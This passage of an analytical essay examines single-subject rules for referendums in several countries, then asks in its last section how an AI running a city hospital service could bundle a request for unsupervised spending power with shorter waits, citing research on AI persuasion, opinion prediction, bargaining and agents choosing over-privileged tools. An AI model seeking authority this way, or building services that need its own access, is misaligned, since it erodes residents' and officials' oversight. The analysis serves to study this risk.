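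Parliament, not a court, decides whether a federal initiative meets this standard. In 1995 it invalidated an initiative that would have cut military spending and used part of the savings for social security. The same people may have supported both changes, but someone could want a smaller army without wanting the money to go to social security.

The Swiss apply the principle more loosely to ordinary laws. In February 2017, 59% of voters rejected a reform of company taxes. The government and parliament then combined a revised reform with about two billion francs a year for the state pension system in one bill. Critics said this broke the unity of subject matter, but the bill went to a single vote in May 2019 and won 66%. Because the tax reform had also changed, the result does not show how many votes the pension money added.

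In Italy, half a million voters can demand a referendum on repealing a law. The Constitutional Court ruled in 1978 that the question in such a referendum must be homogeneous, meaning that a voter must be able to give the same answer to all of it. The court therefore blocked a request to repeal dozens of unconnected articles of the penal code at once.

The Italian requirement applies to these citizens' requests but not to constitutional reforms that parliament has passed. The courts that heard the challenges to Renzi's question in 2016 declined to extend it to such reforms. So a government with a majority in parliament can put a reform as varied as Renzi's to a single vote, while citizens who want to repeal several laws must ask separate questions.

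The Venice Commission's guidance contains a similar standard, its test of an intrinsic connection between the parts of a question.

### The exception for a total revision

Voters cannot easily decide on a new constitution clause by clause, because they might approve a court but reject the article that says who appoints its judges. Separate-vote rules therefore usually exempt a total revision, and some rules for bills have a similar exception. Louisiana, for example, exempts bills that revise or codify a whole system of laws.

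California's separate-vote rule covers only amendments, so legislators gained a way around it in 1962, when they received the power to propose revisions. An official commission warned in 1967 that legislators could "easily get around the limitation" by calling a package a revision. It recommended deleting the rule as ineffective, but the legislature kept it.

In 1966, Californians accepted a revision affecting eight articles of the state constitution, but two years later they rejected one affecting thirteen. The legislature divided the failed revision into four parts for a vote in June 1970, and only one passed. For the November ballot, it divided most of the remaining proposals further and called them amendments. The proposals on how to amend the constitution, which had failed twice in larger packages, passed this time.

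Judges can limit the exception by deciding what counts as a revision. In initiative cases, California's courts look at how much of the constitution's text a measure would change and how deeply it would alter the system of government, so a short measure may qualify if its effects are large enough. The 2006 decision left open how this test applies to the legislature, which had not called its package a revision. In a separate opinion, Justice Moreno asked what would stop legislators from combining two unrelated amendments and labelling them a "partial revision". He also doubted that the label would make ordinary voters look more carefully.

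Counting changed articles would not stop a determined government, because it can rewrite more of the text. Kazakhstan's drafters cited the extent of their changes to justify a new constitution.

Switzerland has used the exception more cautiously. In April 1999 its voters approved a new constitution in a single vote, but the drafters had mainly limited it to restating existing law in modern language. Larger changes to the courts and to citizens' rights of initiative went to separate votes in 2000 and 2003. A country can therefore replace its whole constitution without putting every disputed reform to the same vote.

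### Cooter and Gilbert's test

Cooter and Gilbert proposed in 2010 that courts should stop defining "subject" by topic and look at voters' preferences instead. Two measures could share a question if voters' support for one depends on whether the other passes, and would otherwise need separate questions. As Hasen and Matsusaka describe the test, the majority's view decides the matter, and judges would rely mainly on polls to determine it.

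The test builds on Cooter and Gilbert's earlier argument that voters, unlike legislators, cannot bargain. Easy bargaining tends to leave people better off overall, but an initiative's sponsors do not represent the voters, so their deals may not suit the public. *Reply to Hasen and Matsusaka* (Cooter and Gilbert, 2010) concludes that the average logroll in an initiative probably does harm, even if some do good. It adds that a vote on one issue can show what a majority wants, whereas on several issues at once, majorities may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

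Gilbert had earlier proposed a different test for bills. A bill meets it if each part would win a majority in a separate vote, assuming legislators kept their promises to one another. Logrolls pass this test because the legislators have agreed to support each other's measures, but riders fail. The test for ballot measures is stricter because it separates logrolls as well. The railway and harbour in the earlier example would need separate questions and both would lose, which critics see as a serious drawback.

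Cooter and Gilbert wrote about initiatives, so applying their test to a government's package extends it beyond the cases they discussed. Legislators may have reached a bargain before submitting an amendment, and separate votes could break it. The case for the test is stronger when a package gives more power to the officials who wrote it, because they are then poor representatives of the voters whose consent they need.

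Suppose a court wants to apply the test to two packages. One joins a term reset to pension indexation, and the other joins a new tax to the clinics it would pay for. Pollsters ask 100 voters whether they would want the reset with and without indexation, and the tax with and without the clinics. The answers might look like this.

| Would you want it? | Term reset (other measure: indexation) | Tax (other measure: clinics) |
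|---|---|---|
| Yes, either way | 35 | 5 |
| No, either way | 55 | 30 |
| Only if the other measure passes | 2 | 65 |
| Only if the other measure fails | 8 | 0 |

Only 10 voters link the reset to indexation, so the two need separate questions. The 35 who want the reset either way do not count in favour of combining the two measures, even if all 35 also want indexation. The test is whether voters' opinions on the measures depend on each other, not how popular the measures are. If 80 voters had wanted the reset either way, it would still need its own question, but the government would lose nothing by doing so.

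The tax and the clinics may share a question, because 65 voters are willing to pay the tax only if the clinics open. On separate ballots, those voters would have to guess the result of the clinic vote before deciding on the tax. If they guessed wrongly, the country could get a tax with no clinics, or clinics with no money to run them. Voters face this problem even if many people want the clinics without the tax, because it is enough that support for the tax depends on the clinics.

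The test's result can depend on what people believe. If a president persuaded 60 of the 100 that indexation was safe only under the same leader, and they wanted the reset only for that reason, the test would allow a single question even if the president was wrong.

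## Do these rules stop executives, and what do they cost?

Houston argues that Turkey could have avoided sliding into authoritarian rule if it had had a single-subject rule in 2010. Turkey's constitution let parliament decide whether people would vote on the amendments together or separately, so the governing AKP broke no rule by asking a single question. Houston reasons that a single-subject rule would have required a separate question on the changes to the courts. In her view, opponents could then have concentrated on those changes, more voters would have had to think about what they meant, and the popular rights could not have helped them pass.

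### Would the rule have protected Turkey?

A court could probably have enforced such a rule at the time. In July 2010 the Constitutional Court was still independent enough of the AKP to strike out part of the judicial changes.

But the judicial changes might have passed on their own, because distrust of the old judiciary extended beyond the AKP's own voters. Houston cites surveys by the political scientists Atikcan and Öge, in which voters explained their choice by repeating their party's arguments and very rarely mentioned the amendments' content. She considers this a harm of bundling, since few people can study 26 changes at once, but voters who follow their party on a package may well do the same on a separate question.

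The effect of such a rule would also have depended heavily on how the court defined a subject. Some of the popular clauses, such as the limits on military trials, concerned the courts, as did the new appointment rules. Under a lenient test like California's, the government could probably have kept these clauses and the appointment rules in one question.

Houston suggests the opposition could have introduced the rule before the vote through an ordinary law, a constitutional amendment or a change to parliament's rules of procedure. By her count, the other parties held 41% of the seats. They would have needed votes from about one in six AKP deputies to pass an ordinary law, and about one in three to amend the constitution. She thinks an aspiring autocrat might let the rule through because it does not seem to threaten his position. But the AKP had refused repeated requests to split the package,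 so its leaders probably understood that separate votes could hurt them.

The rule would have made the 2010 changes riskier for the government, but it might not have protected Turkey for long. The 2017 package was mostly new presidential powers, and a lenient court could have let the government put those to voters as a single question.

### Four ways round the rules

Even where a single-subject rule exists, a compliant court may not enforce it. Russian law already required the changes in an amending law to be interrelated, but the Constitutional Court approved the 2020 package anyway. A single-subject rule is therefore most useful before a leader has gained influence over the judges. In Turkey, an independent court would have applied the rule in 2010, but by 2017 the court was much friendlier to the government.

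Governments can also get around these rules by calling the package a total revision. In the 2007 edition of its guidance, which Houston quotes, the Venice Commission says that revising several chapters at once "is equivalent to a total revision". Houston takes this to mean that a government must split such a revision. But the guidance exempts total revisions from its rule on connected questions, so the sentence seems to widen the exemption. Russia's drafters, who spread their changes over chapters 3 to 8, could have cited that sentence.

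A government can also avoid the rules by inventing a voting procedure. Russia held an "all-Russia vote" instead of a referendum, so the law on referendums did not apply. A separate-vote rule in an ordinary referendum law can be avoided in the same way, because it covers only the votes that the law calls referendums. Drafters could prevent this by putting the rule in the constitution and applying it to every public vote on an amendment.

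Finally, a government can put measures to voters as separate questions but let them take effect only together. Kenya's attorney general, Kihara Kariuki, came close to proposing this in January 2021. Muthoni (2021), in *AG's big no to multiple answers in BBI vote*, reported that he thought the election commission could ask one question or several, but that the final decision should be a single yes or no on the whole bill. A rule against packages therefore has to specify both how many questions to print and what happens when one passes and another fails.

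### Kenya's judges disagree

Kariuki was defending the Building Bridges Initiative, a plan by President Uhuru Kenyatta and his former rival Raila Odinga to change Kenya's constitution. A committee appointed by Kenyatta drafted a bill with 74 amendments, one of which would have added 70 parliamentary constituencies. The bill also included tax breaks and loan relief, which one judge later called "clever bait" for young voters. Three courts considered whether Kenyans could vote on the whole bill in a single question.

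In May 2021, five judges of the High Court of Kenya held in *Ndii & others v Attorney General & others* that each proposed amendment needed its own question. They reasoned that a voter might accept some amendments and reject others, and noted that the Elections Act refers to referendum questions, not bills. Muriungi (2021), in *The Kenyan High Court’s BBI Judgment*, welcomed the reasoning but doubted that it would work with 74 amendments. A ballot paper that long would be expensive to print and slow to fill in, and many voters had trouble reading.

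In August the Court of Appeal overruled this part of the judgment, officially by four votes to three. The Elephant's *The Law Is Clear, Power Belongs to the People* (2021) went through the judges' opinions one by one and found no real majority for a single question:

- Judges Nambuye, Okwengu and Kiage formed the minority. Nambuye stressed that the constitution refers to "an amendment" in the singular, and warned that promoters could hide harmful proposals in a long bill.
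- Judge Musinga, the court's president, held that the people vote on a bill, but that they may do so by answering several questions. He also called it improper to put 74 amendments into one bill.
- Judge Gatembu Kairu thought the number of questions should depend on the amendments. Related changes could go together, but the constitution did not allow a single vote on a "hotchpot".
- Judge Tuiyott made no finding, because the election commission had not yet written any question.

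The official count placed Gatembu Kairu in the majority, although he agreed with the minority that a single vote on unrelated amendments was unconstitutional. *The Kenyan Court of Appeal's BBI Judgment* (Nyawa 2021) lists him with the majority and then quotes him in support of the minority. Nyawa especially criticises Musinga, who recognised that the bill contained sweeteners but, in Nyawa's view, read the constitution too literally to do anything about them.

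In March 2022, the Supreme Court agreed with Tuiyott that it was too early to decide. Mwakuni (2025), in *Kenya’s Constitutional Amendments, Referendum Questions and Promoters of Popular Initiatives*, approves of that ruling but objects that three judges gave their opinions anyway. Justice Ouko called the issue premature (The Star, *BBI judgment*, 2022) but also wrote that the constitution puts a draft bill to the people. Justice Njoki Ndungu went further and held that voters should answer one yes-or-no question. The bill failed instead because the president had used a procedure meant for citizens, so Kenyans never voted on it and the issue remains open.

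Waiting for the commission to write the questions is sound legal practice, but it leaves challengers little time. In Kenya, the commission must hold a referendum within 90 days of the president's request. The Building Bridges case took more than ten months from the first judgment to the last. A court that refuses to rule early may therefore have to either rush its decision or cancel the result after people have voted.

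Lithuania's Constitutional Court settled the same issue more firmly in July 2014, though Lithuania's constitution has no explicit separate-vote rule either. The judges inferred from the constitution's provisions on popular sovereignty that a referendum must show what the nation actually wants. They concluded that unrelated amendments may not share a question, and that citizens who petition for a referendum must collect separate signatures for each unrelated issue. Parliament then changed the referendum law to match. Mwakuni recommends that Kenya adopt the Lithuanian approach and group related amendments, which would avoid a ballot with 74 questions.

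### Strict tests and judges' politics

Grouping amendments by subject leaves judges to decide what is related, and their politics may influence the decision. Hasen and Matsusaka looked for this influence in American cases about citizens' initiatives, and summarised the results in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judges’ Political Preferences Seem to Explain Voting in Single Subject Cases* (2011). They collected 765 votes by appeal judges in 154 cases between 1997 and 2006, from two states that applied the single-subject rule leniently (California and Washington) and three that applied it strictly (Colorado, Florida and Oregon).

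The researchers classified each judge as a Democrat or a Republican. If they had no better evidence, they used the party of the governor who had nominated the judge. They classified each initiative as conservative, liberal or neither. A judge "agreed" with an initiative if a Republican was voting on a conservative one or a Democrat on a liberal one. The table shows the share of votes to uphold the initiative.

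| States | Judge agreed | Judge disagreed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 88.3% | 80.6% | 7.7 points |
| Strict | 83.2% | 41.1% | 42.1 points |

Judges in the strict states were nearly as willing as those in the lenient states to uphold initiatives they agreed with, and were strict mainly with initiatives they didn't agree with. The pattern remained after the researchers allowed for the length of the measure, the level of the court and how soon the judge faced an election. The researchers think that judges who have no neutral test to apply fall back on their own opinions, and they do not accuse the judges of deliberate bias.

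The classification is crude because it apparently counts a judge as disagreeing with every initiative that had no clear political leaning, and these made up 19% of the total. The sample is also small, at five states. About 70% of the judges were Democrats and 57% of the initiatives were conservative, so if conservative initiatives in the strict states combined more subjects than liberal ones, some of the apparent bias would be ordinary enforcement of the rules. But only a very large difference in drafting could explain a gap of 42 points.

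Houston responds to such findings by citing later research by Gilbert, who found that both the law and ideology influenced judges. Houston adds that large national packages like Turkey's and Russia's are seldom borderline. That is true of a package that combines a pension guarantee with a term reset, but less true of one in which every clause concerns the courts, where a judge's opinion of the government could easily affect the ruling.

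### Would polls make judges more neutral?

Cooter and Gilbert hoped to reduce this problem by asking whether voters' opinions on the measures depend on each other. Hasen and Matsusaka object that the answer would come from polls, which people can manipulate. A campaign could advertise that two measures are the same issue, and each side could commission a poll worded to suit it. Judges faced with conflicting polls would have to guess, while applying a stricter rule than before. A court might also block a package that a large majority wanted if 51% of people told a pollster that its parts were unconnected.

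They also object that the test would prevent useful trades, such as the one between the railway and harbour supporters in the earlier example.

Cooter and Gilbert accept that some trades are useful, but say this is an objection to having any single-subject rule, not to their way of applying it. They concede that judges who lack good information about voters could still follow their own politics. But judges already do so under the existing tests, and a clearer test should leave fewer doubtful cases. Sponsors could also draft compliant measures more easily, so fewer disputes should reach court.

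Neither side had much evidence about the effects of packages. In *What's Next for the Single Subject Rule?* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011), Hasen and Matsusaka said they knew of no empirical study showing that initiatives with several subjects had harmed the public. They recommended that judges apply the single-subject rule leniently.

The argument about useful trades is weaker when a power clause is attached to a popular measure, since the popular measure could pass alone. The argument about polls is stronger in this case, because a government that writes the package may also control polling, as Kazakhstan's did.

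Houston recommends the test from Cooter and Gilbert's *A Theory of Direct Democracy and the Single Subject Rule* (2010) but states it backwards. She says measures form a single subject if a voter can judge one without knowing whether the other will pass. Cooter and Gilbert require separate questions in that situation. A court that followed Houston's version would let a government put a pension measure and a term reset in one question.

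### Citizens' initiatives and government packages

Marshfield (2026) argues in *Against the Single-Subject Rule for the Citizen Initiative* that American courts now use the rule to block proposals that citizens have a right to put to a vote. Twenty-four states allow citizen initiatives, and courts have become much less tolerant of broad ones since about 2000. Nebraska's supreme court, for example, kept a medical cannabis initiative off the ballot because it covered cultivation, possession, health insurance and other matters. According to CSG Midwest's *Capital Closeup* (2024), Nebraska judges have said that citizens' measures should face a stricter standard than legislators' bills.

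Courts often justify strict enforcement by the rule's history, so Marshfield read all 63 known debates on it in state constitutional conventions, beginning with Pennsylvania's in 1837. Legislatures then spent much of their time on laws for particular people, companies or towns, such as divorces and grants of money. Delegates in Indiana estimated in 1850 that these made up more than 66% of all laws. Legislators traded votes to get them, and Marshfield blames the resulting spending for the debt defaults of a third of the states in the 1830s and 1840s. The rule was meant to discourage such trades and to make laws easier to find, since no one had yet catalogued them properly.

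States began applying the rule to initiatives in 1912. Marshfield found that they assumed citizens should face the same limits as legislators. He concludes that this history does not require courts to forbid an initiative that wins support from different groups by combining several public policies.

He also has more confidence in voters than the courts do. He takes research on referendums to suggest that voters can judge whether a complex proposal improves on the status quo if the campaign is competitive and gives them simple cues, such as who supports each side. He would have judges review general policies leniently and private or local benefits more strictly. If an initiative broke the rule, a court could divide it into separate questions instead of striking it down.

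Most of this argument does not apply to packages proposed by officeholders. The delegates who first adopted the rule wanted to restrain people in government, so its history supports using it against government packages, even though that history weakens the case for using it against citizens' initiatives. A term reset can also be a private benefit. Egypt's 2019 amendments, for example, included an article that applied only to President Sisi, which would seem to call for strict review even under Marshfield's approach.

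The research on voters is not very reassuring either. Russia and Kazakhstan did not have competitive campaigns. Turkey did in 2010, but voters who judge a package correctly can still pass a power clause that most of them oppose, as the pension seekers did in the hundred-voter example.

Splitting a proposal into separate questions is also much easier for a government than for citizens. Campaigners who must split an initiative may have to collect signatures for each part, as the Lithuanian ruling requires, whereas a government can usually add another question to the ballot. This is a good reason to apply a lenient test to citizens' proposals and a strict one to officeholders' proposals, the reverse of Nebraska's approach.

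However, such a distinction would give leaders a reason to use citizens as a front. Kenya's bill officially came from two promoters who had collected signatures, and the courts had to trace it back to the president. Judge Tuiyott spent 18 paragraphs on the evidence for that link, and a more careful president might leave less of it. The judge also warned that a state official could hire or sponsor a citizen to turn a proposal into a bill.

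### Narrower remedies

A constitution could restrain officeholders without limiting what citizens may combine in one measure. It could require a separate vote only for clauses that expand executive power, bar the current leader from benefiting from those clauses, or delay new powers until after an election. The table shows how each rule would have applied to the Russian and Turkish packages, assuming that a court enforced it.

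| Remedy | Russia, 2020 | Turkey, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate vote for power clauses | Voters judge the term reset alone | Voters judge the new appointment rules alone |
| No benefit for the current leader | Putin cannot use the reset | Little effect, since the package left terms alone |
| Delay until after the next national election | Depends on which election counts | The government must win in 2011 first, as it did |

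Kenya comes closest to requiring a separate vote on power clauses. Article 255 of its constitution lists ten matters that only a referendum can change, including the president's term and the independence of the judiciary. Parliament can amend most of the rest alone. In Mwakuni's reading, if parliament passed a bill that combined both kinds of change, only the listed matters would go to the voters, in no more than ten questions. A president could then not use a tax break to win votes for a longer term, because parliament would already have approved the tax break. The list also includes the bill of rights, so a president could still offer new rights on the same day, but in a separate question. Kenya's courts have not confirmed this reading.

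A country could apply this remedy even to a total revision, by holding one vote on the clauses about presidential terms and another on the rest of the new constitution. Judges would need to identify the clauses on executive power, but they would not have to sort dozens of amendments by subject. The remedy still depends on an honest vote, since officials can report a large majority even on a separate question, as Uzbekistan's did in 2002.

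Under Article 128 of South Korea's constitution, an amendment that lengthens the president's term or allows re-election does not apply to whoever is president when it is proposed. That president therefore gains no extra time in office by bundling the amendment with popular measures, and judges do not need to decide what counts as one subject. But the rule covers only time in office, so it would not stop a president from using a bundle to take control of the courts. A president could also try to repeal the rule first or, as in Kazakhstan, replace the whole constitution and rely on the judges to restart the count of terms.

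A delay can apply to any kind of power, but its effect depends on when it ends. Putin could not have run in 2024 if Russia's reset of his presidential terms had taken effect only after that year's election, but a delay until the 2021 parliamentary election would not have stopped him. In the United States, the Twenty-seventh Amendment has since 1992 delayed any change in the salaries of members of Congress until after the next election to the House of Representatives.

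Some countries impose the wait before the vote instead. When Kenya's parliament amends the constitution, each house must wait 90 days between the first and second readings. Russian deputies, by contrast, approved the term reset on the day they first heard of it.

Turkey's 2017 package delayed most of the new presidential powers until after elections due in November 2019, so voters would choose who received them. Erdoğan then brought the elections forward to June 2018, cutting the delay from about 30 months to 14, and won. A delay would restrain a leader more if it ended on a date the leader could not change.

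## How could an AI tie more authority for itself to welcome benefits?

An AI system that helps run a public service could also draft the question put to the people who approve its powers, such as a city's voters, or the officials or company operating the system. As the agenda setter, it could combine a request for more authority with a benefit that most people want.

There seems to be no documented case of an AI tying more authority for itself to popular benefits. Governments use AI to draft laws and sort through responses to public consultations, according to Tech Policy Press' *Governments Are Using AI to Draft Legislation*. David Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, describes political groups that use AI to draft ballot initiatives and persuade voters. In both cases, people still choose what to propose.

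An experiment in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. Language models representing imaginary members of the public held discussions, and an AI "Policy Writer" then drafted rules for swarms, which are groups of AI agents that act together. Some drafts limited the agents instead of giving them new powers, by requiring human approval for high-stakes actions. But the researchers chose the topic, and no rule took effect. Anyone judging the risk therefore has to combine findings about separate abilities, mostly from simulations and online experiments.

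### A city and its hospital waits

Suppose a city's AI manages hospital appointments and staffing. It proposes a plan to shorten waits and, in the same ballot question, asks for the power to move money between budgets without an official's sign-off. Each step of this power lets the AI move another £1 million a year. As in the agenda-setter model, the result depends on one deciding resident. Each step leaves this resident 2 points worse off, and they vote yes only if the whole package leaves them better off.

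| What the AI knows about the value of shorter waits | Steps it can safely request | Cost to the resident | Resident's gain if the value is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 6 and 14 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Exactly 10 | 4 | 8 | 2 |

If the AI knows only the range, it would stop at two steps, because a third would raise residents' loss to 6 and the measure might fail. If it knows that the value is 10, it can ask for four. Residents then give up twice as much authority for the same shorter waits, only because the AI knew more.

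The AI could also gamble. If every value between 6 and 14 is equally likely, a request for four steps passes three times out of four, for an average gain of three steps. An AI that can ask again after a refusal loses little by trying. Accurate knowledge is therefore most useful when a refusal would set the AI back a lot, as in a public vote.

### Knowing what people will accept

Language models can predict many of a person's opinions. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used an AI voice interviewer to question 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and the participants also filled in surveys. In the latest results, the model Claude Opus 5.5 predicted answers the researchers had withheld from it.

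| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on demographic details were barely better than guessing the most common answer, while those based on people's own accounts were a good deal better. An AI that talks to patients every day might collect similar material. But interviews and surveys did not improve predictions in games played for real money, which are closer to the city example than opinion questions are because players had to decide what to give up. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) also found that full personal data improved predictions about individuals only slightly.

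For a public vote, the AI needs to know how opinion divides more than what each resident thinks. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used data from Brazilian volunteers who chose between pairs of policies from the programmes of the two main presidential candidates in 2022. Models trained on some of the choices predicted others more accurately than a rule that people always prefer their own side's policies. Adding the models' predictions to a random sample also improved estimates of what the whole group wanted. Gudiño-Rosero hopes such models will let citizens express views on single proposals instead of a candidate's whole bundle, so the same ability could help voters consider each part of a package separately.

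The city's AI would also need to know how much people will give up for a benefit. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a language model shop for headphones on behalf of imaginary customers, whose maximum prices ranged from $50 to $500. Another model read the conversations and estimated each maximum. When the shopping model had only a description of the customer, the estimates rose almost dollar for dollar with the true maximum, with an average error of $48. When it had only a confidential budget, they rose by just 21 cents per dollar. People can therefore reveal what they would pay by describing their needs to a helpful system, though Alavi and Nozari wrote each description to suggest a price level, and real people are less consistent.

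Models can bargain poorly when they must work out a buyer's limit themselves. In Lei's *PrefBench* (2026), language models sold car options to simulated buyers with hidden preferences. They closed more than 99% of deals, but the best model's average profit was $6,749, barely above the $6,572 from random pricing. A simple rule for making concessions earned $14,774. A model like this might win the city's vote while asking for much less authority than residents would have accepted.

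### Many packages and many bargains

A government might test a few versions of a package in polls, but an AI could compare far more. With 12 possible benefits and 6 possible powers, each either included or left out, there are 262,144 possible packages. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best options found so far, to search sets of policy measures. Each set's score combined harm reduction, cost and public participation. When harm reduction had no weight, the search settled on a single cheap measure. A search that scored packages only by expected votes and authority gained would likewise ignore their other effects.

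A proposer could also test packages on simulated voters before the real vote. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) had language-model agents vote on transport policies in simulated referendums. But unlike the all-knowing agenda setter that Jones and colleagues imagined, an AI would have to rely on imperfect predictions. A search through thousands of packages also tends to pick those whose support the model has overestimated, so the chosen package would probably get less support from real voters than predicted.

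In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had a language model play three representatives, each told to get the most points for its own group. One of them was the agenda setter and made the only final offer. GPT-4.1 played 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and every one left a group worse off than if the vote had failed. When all three representatives had to agree, only two offers passed, and both benefited all three groups.

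Models were worse at finding offers that would pass. In 60 further games that required unanimity, a Qwen model got a deal through only six times. In one game, the groups would receive 41, 42 and 42 points if the vote failed, and the model offered them 77, 33 and 71. The second representative, whose group would have lost points, refused, though the offer would have passed under majority rule. When the researcher showed the model how many groups would gain from each plan, it reached a deal in 31 of the 60 games. These were small games with known payoffs, but the results suggest that a simple aid can help a model get many more deals passed.

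A ballot measure offers every voter the same package, but an AI that asks users for permission one at a time can offer each a different one. Suppose the authority covers each patient's own records and appointments, and each step of it again takes 2 points off the package's value to the patient. Three patients value the service at 6, 10 and 14 points. If the AI must make the same request to everyone and wants all three to accept, it can ask for two steps from each, or six in total. With separate requests, it can get two, four and six steps, or twelve in total. Authority over the city's spending cannot vary from person to person because everyone lives under the same budget, but the AI could promise different benefits to different districts in return for it.

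*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that the best model sellers opened with prices far above cost and lowered them gradually. They got different prices from different buyers and still closed nearly as many deals as possible. They did better than the sellers in *PrefBench*, so bargaining skill seems to vary a lot with the model and the task.

People's decisions about permissions are also fairly predictable. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a system that predicts what data a user will let an agent use. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that their decisions depended on the scope and risk of a request, the task and the environment. Lack of time and fatigue also affected how closely they monitored an agent, so a busy or tired user might approve much wider access without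 checking the request carefully. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a more deliberate version of this risk, in which a highly capable AI manipulates poorly informed users into giving it more permissions.

### When the proposer also explains the question

In most free referendums, opponents and journalists help explain what a measure would do. If residents ask the city's AI to summarise a measure it proposed, they rely on the proposer's account.

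The organisation behind a model can bias such explanations. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examined a feature of the social network X in which the model Grok explains posts. Grok's explanations of posts about abortion favoured the pro-life side, and the researchers traced this to one part of X's instructions to the model. Their simulations suggest that such a bias can grow as it spreads through a network.

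Conversations with an AI can also change people's views. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first, people talked about a British policy with either an AI or a human persuader. On a 100-point scale, the AI moved them about 13 points towards its side, compared with a neutral chat. Elite debaters, who had prepared for hours and could win a £1,000 prize, moved them about 8 points. Across the first two experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI.

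The AI's advantage seemed to come from the amount of information it gave. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and people were poor at telling which were false. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters.

Among people whom the researchers contacted again after 5 to 10 months, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a power that residents had approved in a vote would remain in force even after their opinions drifted back.

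*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Both had a larger effect than tailoring messages to the individual, and both made the models' claims less accurate. Personal data may therefore help an AI more in choosing what to offer people than in describing the offer.

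Chatbots have also changed opinions on a real ballot measure. In a study reported by Scientific American, 500 people talked with chatbots about a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelics, and opinions shifted more than in conversations about presidential candidates. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* puts the shift on the ballot measure in double digits on a 100-point scale. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as attitudes. But people in these experiments had agreed to discuss politics. Many residents would not spend a quarter of an hour discussing hospital budgets with a chatbot, and those who did might also hear from the other side.

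An AI could also draft its proposal after consulting residents. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) discusses the Habermas Machine, a system that turns a group's opinions into a joint statement. It outperformed human mediators and left groups less divided. After participants criticised its first statements, it gave minority views more than proportional weight. An AI with these skills could find a proposal that residents prefer, or wording that hides the parts they would disagree about.

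Vague wording made agreement easy in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues. All 1,000 simulated discussions about swarms ended in the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. To produce real disagreement, the researchers had to make the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities. Similarly, residents might approve "flexible hospital funding" more readily than a power to move £4 million without a signature.

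The researchers then tried the budget task with 746 people. Participants preferred having their own AI agent speak for them over giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone, but most would rather have taken part directly than used either method.

### Building a service that needs the access

An AI that designs a service can make the benefit depend on the AI's own access. A government can't create that kind of dependence by putting pensions and presidential terms in one ballot question, because pensions can be paid whoever is president.

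Suppose the city's AI could shorten waits in two ways. It could recommend each payment to an official, who would approve it within the hour, and this would be worth 9 points to the deciding resident. Or it could pay staffing agencies directly, which is slightly faster and worth 10 points. If the AI builds only the second version, residents who refuse it spending power really will lose the shorter waits. With four steps of spending power, the package is worth 10 − 8 = 2 points to the deciding resident, who votes yes even though the version with an official, which is not on the ballot, would have been worth more.

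Such a package could pass Cooter and Gilbert's test, because residents would truthfully say they want the AI to have spending power only if it comes with shorter waits. That dependence would be real, but the AI's design would have created it.

Agents already tend to use more access than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 tasks in simulated workplaces. Each task came with six software tools that could all do the job, but three gave the agent more access or authority than the others. Six models used one of those three in more than 30% of tasks when a narrower tool was still available. Three models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, did so in less than 10%.

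Temporary faults, such as a lost connection, made the agents more likely to choose tools with wider access. GPT-5.2 began with a high-access tool in only 5 tasks, but it switched to one after trying one narrower tool in 13 tasks and after trying two in 35. Further training substantially reduced this tendency. An agent that chooses tools this way while building a service could end up with a design that needs wide access, without any plan to win a vote.

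Product design can also tie benefits to an agent's access to user data. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they used few of the methods researchers have proposed for matching permissions to a user's request. The agents tended to offer only constant permission requests or automatic AI safeguards, which users could not always control. If a product has no narrower setting, a user who wants an agent to read one calendar entry may have to give it access to the whole account.

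### Does the AI have to want power?

Some benefits do need the authority. If a ward runs short of nurses at three in the morning and no official can approve spending until nine, a limited power to hire temporary staff would help patients. Suppose shorter waits are worth 5 points with that delay but 10 if the AI has one step of spending power. If we subtract 2 points for the added power, residents still gain 8, which is more than 5, so they are right to accept it. Yang and colleagues also accept that some tasks require higher access, which is why they tested only tasks that did not.

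The evidence on bargaining and persuasion does not show that models want authority for themselves. The representatives in Ali's games tried to get points because they were instructed to, and the persuasion models argued for positions researchers had assigned.

The AI's operator may be the one who gains. A mayor might welcome a system that can spend without the council's approval, and a supplier might earn more from a service that is hard to replace. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in their 2026 persuasion study that influence could pass to the companies that control the most persuasive models, since they can decide what those models will argue for. If the operator chooses the package and uses the AI only to predict opinion and write the campaign, the vote differs from an ordinary package vote only in that the operator has better tools.

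Bundling could also arise because an operator rewards the AI for winning approval. Suppose the operator gives it a list of requests and scores it by the share that pass. In the hundred-voter example, if voters decide the two measures separately, the pension guarantee passes and the power clause fails, for a score of 50%. If the AI combines them in one question, both pass and the score is 100%. If the operator used the average yes vote instead, the package would still score slightly higher, at 65% compared with 62.5%. The AI would only have to try different groupings and keep the one that scored best.

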